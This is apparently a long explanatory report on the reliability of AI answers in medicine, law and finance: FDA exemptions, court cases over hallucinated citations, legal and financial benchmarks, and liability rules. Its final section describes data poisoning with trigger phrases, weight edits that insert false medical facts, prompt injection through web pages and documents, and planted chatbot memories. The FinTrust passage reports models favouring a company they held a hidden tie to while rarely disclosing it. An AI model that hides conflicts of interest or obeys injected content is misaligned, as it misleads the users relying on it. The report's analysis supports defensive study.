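In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, and Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026) lists the four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

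The last condition is a legal version of the demand for a traceable basis. A model can partly satisfy it by citing a guideline that the doctor can open. The model's own explanation is weaker evidence because it may not match the recommendation. In the respiratory case, the explanation supported sending the patient to hospital, but the recommendation did not.

The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026. It now tolerates software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. Use in urgent decisions used to rule out an exemption almost automatically. It no longer does, but according to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), urgency still counts against an exemption, because a doctor with no time to consider other information is more prone to automation bias.

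The exemption covers advice to professionals, so a chatbot that advises patients can't rely on it. Such a chatbot may still escape device regulation, depending on what its maker intends it for. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, says companies work hard to avoid having their products classed as medical devices. Millions of people were using ChatGPT Health by September 2026, when MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

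On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that suggests judging risk on two scales. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes these as how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. A program that explains the word "anticoagulant" would be low on both, and one that adjusts a patient's warfarin dose by itself would be high on both. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, developers would test a device's competence on benchmarks, confirm the results in clinical use and monitor the device after sale. This process would address the gap between exam scores and real use if the clinical step involved the people who will use the device.

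None of this is binding yet. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the FDA's paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on October 19. In early November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency had received hundreds and still planned to develop a policy. Bressman would prefer to license clinical AI much as states license doctors, with common standards for entry and continuing supervision. He thinks passing a board-style exam no longer means much, because a model can pass one and still invent facts or tell users what they want to hear.

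Responsibility is clearest when a clinician decides how to use the model's answers in treating a patient. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians kept full responsibility for their decisions, according to ReachMD. The FDA's discussion paper also considers letting companies that build general models file information about them with the agency for device makers to use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. That duty is to the regulator and doesn't determine who compensates an injured patient.

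The woman with the sore back who asks a general chatbot has no clinician treating her and probably isn't using a regulated device. If she follows the answer and has a bleed, she can try to sue the chatbot's developer, but she would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care and that the answer caused the bleed. A pharmacist who gave her the same advice would already owe her a professional duty.

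## What does law require of a model's answers?

A lawyer who signs a court filing is professionally responsible for every authority it cites, no matter who or what found it. Authorities are the earlier decisions, statutes and regulations on which a legal argument rests. Each one must exist, support the point for which the lawyer cites it, and still be good law, meaning that no later decision or statute has overturned it. The other side has every reason to look for mistakes, and a judge who finds one often describes it in a published decision. Medical errors seldom leave such a record, so it is unusually easy in law to see what happens when people act on a model's answers without checking them.

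### From one case to more than 2,000

The first well-known failure was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the court questioned these decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* attributes the fine partly to the lawyers "doubling down" instead of promptly correcting the record.

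Judge Castel attached one of the invented cases to his decision as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, then loaded the invented case's full text, with links to other invented cases. They removed it within days, but until then a lawyer checking whether the case was real could have found it there.

In 2025 Damien Charlotin, who teaches law in Paris, began a database of cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few cases in which the use of AI was never confirmed. It had 712 cases at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, found 2,184 on the database's page in October 2026. *Meet the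 researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 by late November.

The pace seems to have slowed. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Some of this fall is probably because decisions take time to reach the database. Those figures add up to 1,390, but the database grew by more than 1,600 over the same period, so over 200 of the additions were presumably older decisions. More decisions from the summer and autumn will probably be added too.

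Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. Some evidence from outside law supports this. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis in which the newest models almost never cited nonexistent academic sources.

Most of the people caught are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 American entries as of October 2026, Vaquill counted 885 from people representing themselves and 587 involving a lawyer. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of British entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. But American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October.

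*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) examined 114 of the American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer. This doesn't show that small firms are more careless, because the analysis did not compare their share of errors with their share of filings. Of the 34 cases that identified a tool, 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw's AI tools.

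Others in the justice system have made similar mistakes. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a police officer who asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a mother's interviews into a victim's statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* reports that two US federal judges issued rulings full of errors after failing to verify AI output.

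Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis that classed 53% of 3,609 errors as invented citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations. Models can also get the facts of a case wrong. ChatGPT invented police testimony in a New Mexico murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

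A simple search will usually expose an invented case. A real case that doesn't support the lawyer's point will pass the same search, and Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a quick skim may even confirm that it concerns a related area of law. Invented cases make up 53% of known errors, perhaps partly because they are the easiest to catch. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

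### What the count can't show

The database covers only errors that somebody noticed and a court then wrote about, and nobody knows how many other briefs contain such errors. In one Kansas case, the judge gave a warning without establishing whether the plaintiff's brief contained invented material. Charlotin ran the brief through his own checking software and found at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations.

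Calculating an error rate also requires knowing how many filings AI helped to write. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases since January 2023, a ratio of about one in 42,000. A lawyer can learn very little about her chatbot from that ratio, because many of the 40 million cases probably involved no AI and nobody has checked every citation in the rest.

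Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* comes closer to providing a useful denominator. It reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, but an AI detector could flag from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

Changes in the count are hard to interpret without a good denominator. The count could rise because more people use chatbots or because judges look harder for errors. It could fall because models have improved or because judges have stopped writing about a problem they now consider routine.

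### Tests of legal research tools

Estimating an error rate requires checking every answer, including the ones that look fine. The best-known test of this kind is from 2024, when legal publishers were promoting research tools built on retrieval. These tools search a legal database for documents related to a question, and a language model then uses those documents to write an answer. LexisNexis was advertising its linked citations as "100% hallucination-free".

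For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them in advance, so that they could not choose convenient ones after seeing the answers. They tested three commercial tools and GPT-4, and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a point. The commercial tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

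Retrieval doesn't show whether a case is still good law, because an overruled decision can match the wording of a question perfectly. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI relied on the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

The study was published in a journal in 2025 and people still quote its figures, but those figures describe products from 2024. The researchers also designed the questions partly to find weaknesses, so the figures were never a good estimate of how often the tools failed in ordinary use.

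*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that is larger but narrower, with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular American states have particular rules on unemployment insurance. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool reported 596 rules that were not in the answer key. Lexis+ AI made far fewer such errors but missed 71% of the rules in the key. A lawyer can catch a false rule by looking it up, but would have to redo the research to find a missing one.

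STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped develop, scored 83%. Many of its apparent errors were rules that US Department of Labor lawyers had missed when compiling the answer key, a job that takes teams of lawyers more than six months. Correcting the key raised STARA's score to 92%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the commercial tools, because the researchers did not correct their scores this way and Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per query. Even so, the result suggests that a well-designed tool can find law that experts overlook. STARA would still be wrong 8% of the time, which is forty times the error rate at which the lawyer in the earlier example could stop checking.

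Models do much worse when they can't look anything up. In *LegalCiteBench* (Chen and Yin, 2026), the strongest of 21 models scored below 7 out of 100 at supplying citations from memory. The models often gave a specific but incorrect authority, which a hurried lawyer is likely to copy into a brief.

Software can also do some of the checking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether models could find errors planted in 1,300 excerpts from briefs. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, found 84.4% of the errors when it could take several steps to investigate each excerpt. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55%. These two figures imply that about three in five of its warnings were false alarms.

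*From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that, on such tests, models reliably detect citations to cases that don't exist but not misrepresentations of what real cases decided. The models therefore help least with misrepresentations, which are the errors people find hardest to spot.

### Duties, certificates and fines

Courts have mostly enforced a duty that existed long before chatbots. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it. The American Bar Association confirmed in 2024 that lawyers must check AI's work, but said the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, is stricter. Straight Arrow News reports that it expects lawyers to personally read and verify every citation they file, and that it fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen false citations and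 misstatements.

A lawyer who uses a specialist tool is still responsible for its errors. In another Sixth Circuit case, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, and the court warned that even tools from trusted companies carry a risk of error.

Some courts have added their own requirements. UNC Law Library notes that the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules in May 2026 to make filers verify that their authorities exist and their citations are accurate. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for all its cases but decided against it. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification duty on a single firm after sanctioning its lawyers.

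Other courts require lawyers to label work that AI helped produce. Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal news site Above the Law, expects these rules to become useless. In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), he argues that AI will soon be part of so much software that every document would need the label.

The penalties vary widely. Vaquill found a dollar figure for only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. Among those 158, the median was $3,000, and the largest, in an Oregon case, was $110,204. Clients can suffer too. A federal court in New York entered judgment against one party because its lawyer kept filing false citations after several warnings, according to National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* (2026).

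The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion.

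Financial penalties have become less common per case, despite the record fines. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, counts them in 97 of 524 American cases in 2025 (19%) and 58 of 668 in 2026 by late July (9%). Disciplinary referrals fell from 11% of cases to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to penalties. But punishment became rarer before the recent slowdown, which would be odd if fear of punishment were the main cause. Charlotin's explanation, that the models have improved, seems more likely.

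Judges often punish concealment more severely than the original mistake. The Fifth Circuit fined one lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In Mayer and colleagues' terms for trust, a court can forgive a lapse in ability more easily than a lapse in integrity. This difference probably helps preserve judges' trust in lawyers, because it gives a lawyer who discovers a false citation a reason to report it.

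### Who pays for the checking

These rules give a judge a reason to trust a filing, because someone who could lose their licence has vouched for it, but they don't make a model's answers more accurate. In practice, they mainly affect who bears the burden of checking those answers.

If a lawyer files ten citations without looking them up, her opponent and the judge each have to do it. If checking a citation costs $20, she saves $200 and costs the other two $400 in total. A federal judge in Laredo, Texas, complained in 2025 that one of the country's busiest courts had few resources to spare for finding AI's errors. Making the lawyer reimburse her opponent moves part of the cost back to her. Bloomberg Government reports that a court ordered an Illinois firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that had discovered their fake citations.

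It makes sense to make the person filing responsible for checking the document, because she can do it once, before anyone else spends time on it. Penalties also give a lawyer who would otherwise lose little from an error more reason to check, but they have to be likely as well as large. Suppose courts catch one false citation in ten and fine the lawyer $3,000 each time. Her expected fine is then $300 per false citation, so the fine alone would justify spending $20 to check each citation only if more than about 7% of them were false.

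A certificate adds little to this. In Kansas, three lawyers signed AI-assisted briefs without checking them, and they would presumably have signed a certificate too. A certificate may remind an honest lawyer to check, but a judge who receives one still can't safely assume the citations are real.

The rules suit people representing themselves even less, and they make up most of those caught. They have no licence to lose, and in Charlotin's entries for January 2026 they mostly received warnings. Checking is also hardest for them. Liu and colleagues point out that people without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage, and even the lawyers in *Mata* blamed their limited subscription. A stricter duty to verify could discourage some of them from filing, and a chatbot may be the only legal help they can afford.

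Making checks easier would help both groups. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied cases that the claimant wins because the defendant never responds. With no opponent to find mistakes, the court has to find them itself. An audit of 188 debt cases in Los Angeles found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should not have granted judgment at all. When reviewers used an AI assistant that cited the documents behind its answers, they made up to 62% fewer errors and took up to 34% less time. The largest gains were on requirements that involve searching through many documents, where an unaided reviewer is most likely to miss something.

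## What does finance require of a model's answers?

Some questions about money have answers anyone can look up, such as what interest an account pays or how much profit a company made last year. They are as easy to check as whether a cited legal case exists. But whether a particular person should put her savings into a particular fund depends on her age, debts, other savings and how well she could cope with a loss. Nobody can look that answer up, and advice that suits her may be terrible for her neighbour.

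Financial rules treat the two kinds of question differently. *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), an article by the Gibraltar law firm Hassans, describes the British rules. Education explains how something works, and guidance describes a person's options without telling them which to choose. Targeted support, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced in April 2026, lets firms suggest ready-made options to groups of customers in similar circumstances. Advice is a personal recommendation, and a firm needs the FCA's authorisation to give it. The firm must make sure the recommendation suits the client, keep records and offer a way to get redress. Advisers must also explain the risks and disclose any conflict of interest, meaning any reason they have to recommend something other than what is best for the client.

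A chatbot can go through all these stages in one conversation. It can explain what a pension is, list the options and then, if pressed, say what it would do in the user's position.

### An accurate answer that serves someone else

Suppose a 40-year-old woman wants to invest £50,000 until she is 65, and asks a chatbot for a fund that tracks global stock markets. Two funds hold the same shares, but one charges 0.2% a year and the other 0.9%. The chatbot recommends the more expensive one because the chatbot's operator earns a commission on it. Its stated reasons are that the fund is well established, holds shares in thousands of companies and suits someone who won't need the money for 25 years.

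If the shares grow by 5% a year before charges, she will have about £136,500 at 65, whereas the cheaper fund would have given her about £161,400. Checking each statement in the answer would not reveal the problem, because they are all true. She may never discover it, since her fund does grow and she has no reason to look at the one she didn't buy.

An adviser's legal duty to put the client's interests first is called a *fiduciary duty*. It differs from a duty to be accurate, as the US case *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963) shows. A firm had bought shares shortly before recommending them in its newsletter, then sold them at a profit when the price rose. The Supreme Court held that the regulator could make the firm disclose this practice without proving that the firm meant to harm its readers or that any of them had lost money.

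Accuracy tests measure what Mayer and colleagues call ability, but loyalty is closer to what they call benevolence and integrity. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI that the FCA commissioned, warns that chatbot companies may develop referral arrangements and paid placement before financial regulation catches up. An outsider could also bias a recommendation without the operator's knowledge, for example by planting it in an assistant's memory of its user.

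An investigator would need records of more than the woman's conversation with the model. She can save that conversation, but it won't include the operator's contract with the fund or its hidden instructions to the model.

### Two tests of professional conduct

*FINTRUST* (Hu, Hu et al., 2025) tests models for this kind of disloyalty as part of a larger benchmark. Its 15,680 items cover truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency and the ability to draw new conclusions from company reports. The researchers tested eleven models: four commercial models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), four general models with downloadable weights (Llama 4, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1), and three models specialised in finance (Fin-R1, XuanYuan-FinX1 and DianJin-R1).

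For the transparency items, the researchers paired a company whose share price rose (Company A) with one whose share price fell (Company B). They gave each model several months of share prices and social media posts, and recorded which company it preferred as an investment. They used a system prompt, an instruction that a chatbot's operator writes and users don't normally see, to tell the model that it had an ownership tie to one of the companies. Some versions of the prompt also required transparency.

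When the tie was to Company B, most models tended to favour Company B. Telling them to be transparent made them choose Company A even less often. They also rarely mentioned the tie. The seven models that gave only short reasoning with their answers disclosed it 0.5% to 7.2% of the time. The other four mentioned it in their long reasoning 3.3% to 14.1% of the time, but a customer who read only the final answer might have missed it.

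The evidence of disloyalty is that the models' preference changed when the ownership did. Preferring Company B is not a mistake in itself, because nobody can reliably predict share prices from this sort of material. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models hid the tie because they treated it as sensitive information. That is plausible, because a model should keep a customer's account number private and could wrongly treat an adviser's conflict of interest the same way, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

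The models also made more ordinary mistakes. When the researchers removed the figures needed to answer a question, the models still answered confidently 16% to 38% of the time. On calculations from financial documents, the best model was right 64% of the time.

These models are well out of date, and newer ones probably do much better at the arithmetic. Lijo's 2026 audit found no errors in financial briefs, which is some evidence of this, although writing a short brief is probably easier than FinTrust's calculations. There is less reason to expect loyalty to improve, because developers train models to follow an operator's instructions, and a more capable model could promote the operator's fund more persuasively.

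Trident-Bench tests whether a model will help a professional break the rules. In *TRIDENT*, Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that violate the codes of conduct of the CFA Institute (a body for investment professionals), the American Bar Association and the American Medical Association. They kept only the requests that three experts unanimously judged to be violations, which left 911 in finance, 887 in law and 837 in medicine. A model should refuse all of them. Two other models scored each response from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance.

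Of the 19 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the most reliable at refusing, while several that specialised in law or finance did worst. When asked how to present only the profitable years in a performance report, the finance model FinGPT refused because this would be misleading, but FS-LLaMA, another finance model, began to explain how some advisers do it. Size doesn't seem to be the main reason for such differences, since Llama Guard 4, a fairly small model trained to reject harmful requests, refused almost as reliably as GPT-4o.

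A bank therefore shouldn't assume that a model sold as a finance specialist has learned a financial adviser's duties. A perfect score on Trident-Bench wouldn't prove that it has, because the benchmark's requests come from users who want to cheat somebody else. A model could refuse all 911 financial requests and still leave the woman with £50,000 worse off by recommending the more expensive fund.

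### When everyone gets the same tip

A share can become a worse investment because a chatbot has recommended it to many people, whereas a film is no worse for being widely recommended. Suppose investors normally trade £2 million of a small company's shares a day, and a chatbot's recommendation leads 10,000 users to invest £1,000 each. Their £10 million equals five days of normal trading, so they will probably push the price up. The tip may have been sound for the first person who followed it but bad for the last, who paid much more for the same shares. Anyone who already owned the shares and could influence the chatbot would profit much as the newsletter firm did.

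Human advisers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out across a market, but language models tend to make the same ones. They may also favor the same industries. Hu and colleagues asked models to choose "buy" or "sell" for American companies without any other information, and measured how much the choices differed between industries. The average difference ranged from 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3 to 1.18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, on a scale where researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. These comparisons between models are rough, because Hu and colleagues had to use a different measure for models whose probabilities weren't available.

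Regulators worry about how this could affect the whole financial system. Mills warns that if many firms use similar models for lending, pricing or investment recommendations, their decisions could amplify market movements or cut off the same group of customers at once. Widespread use of AI agents to move savings could also, in theory, change how banks price their accounts. CNA's *Financial services AI dangers highlighted by regulator's review* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has signalled that AI agents may need separate rules to contain the risk to the financial system.

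These are fears about what could happen, but the British authorities have measured how widely people and firms use AI. In an FCA survey of people aged 18 to 40 who own investments or are considering them, 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on information from AI, according to LBC's *Brits using AI to help them invest 'may not be protected'*. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 86% of 196 firms used AI. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

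So the conditions for herding are developing, but these surveys don't show that a model's advice has made customers buy or sell the same things at the same time, or that it has moved a market. Investors also follow each other without AI, so a convincing study would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who don't use one. Chatbots might even reduce herding if they tailored their advice to each person, because a retired teacher and a graduate with debts should get different answers.

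### Who is liable in Britain

If a bank's chatbot gives a customer bad advice, the bank is responsible. The FCA confirmed this on November 24, 2026, when it set out what it expects of companies that offer AI agents. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for complying with the rules even if another company supplied the AI. They must understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and how to control those risks.

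A customer who acts on bad advice from a general chatbot such as ChatGPT has much less protection. The FCA does not currently regulate these chatbots. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms for free, told LBC that chatbot users could not bring complaints to it. Mills notes that consumer protection law may provide redress in some cases. Many people don't know this. In the FCA's survey of younger investors, 44% believed that it regulates financial information from AI, and nearly a third expected compensation if the advice went wrong.

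The FCA is not asking for new powers yet. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October that the boundary of regulation may eventually have to move, but that this was for society and Parliament to decide, The Legal 500 reports. In July, Mills recommended that the FCA review, within three to six months, how people use general chatbots to manage their money. Meanwhile, the FCA wants AI companies to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information.

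The FCA has been firmer about agents that act. An agent that moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions may need authorisation, and its maker can't avoid this by calling itself a technology company. The FCA's position seems to have affected at least one product. Seers reports in *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse* that Meta's Muse agent can use American customers' bank balances and investment holdings to give personalised guidance. The version Meta launched in Britain on the day of the FCA's statement can't do this, and Meta says it will connect Muse to British banks only after talking to regulators and getting any licences it needs.

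The Bank of England is more concerned with the stability of the system than with individual customers. Breeden said that existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents, and that it is probably unrealistic to have a person approve everything they do. UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, points out that an error by one agent can spread through a chain of others, making it harder to find the source and decide who is liable.

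Hassans considers it unworkable to treat every chatbot that gives personal recommendations as a financial adviser, and expects that doing so would mostly make models refuse questions about money. Those refusals would do real harm, because only 9% of British adults get regulated advice in a given year. Among adults with at least £10,000 they could invest, 61% keep all or most of it in cash. If the woman with £50,000 had left it in an account paying 2%, she would have about £82,000 at 65, much less than even the more expensive fund would probably give her.

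On the other hand, a bad answer can be hard to undo. Debt advisers told Mills they had to steer some clients back to a safer course after those clients got incorrect information from a general chatbot. The disclaimers the FCA wants might make such people more careful about errors, but wouldn't protect the woman with £50,000 unless they also disclosed the commission.

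## How can an attack corrupt some answers and leave the rest sound?

The operator of a chatbot can bias its recommendations by changing its hidden instructions. An outsider, such as a company that sells one brand of ibuprofen, usually can't change those instructions, so it has to influence something else the answer depends on.

An answer depends on the model's weights and on the text the model reads before it starts writing. The weights come from training data, much of which developers collect from the public web, where anyone can publish. The text includes the user's question, and many chatbots use retrieval to add documents to it. Some also add facts stored from earlier conversations, such as a user's allergies. The user may also upload a file, such as a letter from a hospital.

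An outsider could corrupt a chatbot's answers in several ways, which differ in how many people they affect and for how long. *Data poisoning*, or planting false or harmful material in the data a model learns from, can affect everyone who uses the finished model. A doctored web page affects only people whose chatbot retrieves it. A false entry in a chatbot's memory affects one user, but can keep affecting them until somebody deletes it. A change to a single message affects one conversation.

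The model reads the user's messages and web pages as one series of tokens. Developers label the user's text and train the model to give it priority over web pages, but the model can still treat a sentence on a web page as a request. *Prompt injection* exploits this by hiding instructions in material the model reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. An outsider can also plant a false claim, instead of instructions, for the model to treat as true.

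### Who is steering the chatbot?

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, distinguish direct prompt injection, in which the user types the attack, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attack arrives in outside material such as an email or a search result. Security researchers have used direct injection to manipulate the medical chatbot Doctronic in their own sessions. Someone who gets a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose this way knows they caused the recommendation and is unlikely to follow it. The attack shows that the chatbot's safeguards can fail, but not that a patient who asks an honest question will be told to take the dangerous dose. To cause that, an outsider would have to change what the patient's chatbot reads.

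Models seem less able to resist attacks that come from outside the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed into the chat rarely worked on GPT-5.6, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

### False claims in the training data

In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone, and his team simulated data poisoning by planting AI-written medical misinformation in the Pile, a popular collection of training text. Replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one word in 100,000, significantly increased the risk of harmful medical answers. The most popular open benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the poisoned models.

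Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of planted documents matters much more than their share of the training text. Larger models are therefore not necessarily harder to poison, even though they learn from more text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, including the largest, where they made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

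In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Phrases that closely resembled the trigger had almost no effect, so the planted behaviour was precise as well as rare. A company that wanted to promote its ibuprofen might not need a secret phrase, since the brand name could act as the trigger.

Gibberish and German are much easier to notice than a false statement about a drug, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents could teach a model to give false advice. Commercial models can also be far larger than 13 billion weights, and developers train them further after they have learned from the web. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the switch to German slowly became less reliable. Developers can't count on this decline, because its rate varied with how the researchers had mixed in the planted text.

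Someone with a copy of a model's weights can change them directly. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) altered 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false biomedical facts, and tested the method on 1,025 such facts. The model repeated the false facts but performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. An outsider can't easily do this to a model on its developer's own servers, so the risk is greater for a hospital that downloads a free model from a source it hasn't verified.

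### False claims in documents

A model with sound weights can still repeat a falsehood from a document. Omar and colleagues tested this on 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Two physicians took real hospital discharge notes and added one false recommendation to each. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

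Although the basic prompt asked the models to identify incorrect or invented medical information, they accepted the false recommendation in nearly half of these cases. They were less likely to accept false claims from social media. Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, said in Mount Sinai's press release that current systems can "treat confident medical language as true by default".

Larger models usually accepted fewer false claims. Those with fewer than 10 billion weights accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, GPT-4o was the least susceptible, and models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that a medical model will be better at spotting false medical claims.

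Some of the false recommendations were fairly mild, such as avoiding citrus fruit before a laboratory test, so these percentages are not rates of dangerous advice. The test applies equally to a tired doctor's mistake, because the model receives the same sentence whether somebody wrote it carelessly or maliciously.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate manipulation of web searches. They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and for each question they chose a product or service for an imaginary attacker to promote. When a model searched the web, the researchers' software replaced one to three of the top results with invented material. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the chosen product or service.

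Attack success rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and averaged 13.4%. Cheaper models were generally easier to fool than more expensive ones from the same company, and users cannot see this difference. Chen and colleagues warn that price could come to determine how safe people's answers are.

Instructions hidden in a page succeeded only 0.3% of the time on average. A page from an invented institution succeeded 14.2% of the time, three pages that seemed to agree independently 24.8%, and three pages that cited one another 37.2%. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeating one source made little difference, but adding apparently different sources greatly increased the success rate. The model treated agreement between sources as evidence and, as is probably true of many human readers, did not account for the possibility that they all came from the same person.

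Telling a model that a claim is popular may sway it less than giving it false evidence. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study, an appeal to popularity reduced acceptance of false claims from nearly a third of prompts to about an eighth. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast suggests that models can detect a bad argument more easily than false evidence.

### Failed attacks that still changed the answer

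Chen and colleagues also looked at attacks they had scored as failures. Another model rated how far each answer had moved from a correct reference answer towards the attacker's aim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then subtracted the rating for the same question without an attack. When the planted pages cited one another, 15.0% of the failed attacks had still moved the answer by at least 0.3. Across all methods, the figure was about 6%, or 183 of 2,973 failures.

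Some of these shifts are probably ordinary variation between runs. Hidden instructions almost never succeeded and on average moved answers slightly away from the attacker's aim, yet 2.5% of their failures still came with a shift this large. But 15.0% is well above that. Suppose an attack fails to make a chatbot recommend a fund but does make it leave out its usual warning about high charges. The success rate would count this as a failed attack, even though the customer didn't get information she needed.

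Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker's material had already reached the search results, so their percentages show how often such material misleads a model, not how often people encounter it.

### Planted memories

There is better evidence that companies are trying to influence chatbots' memories. In February 2026, Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* described 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies, found in 60 days of email traffic. The companies worked in industries including health, finance and legal services. They offered readers a button to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opened the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in, which also included an instruction to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source.

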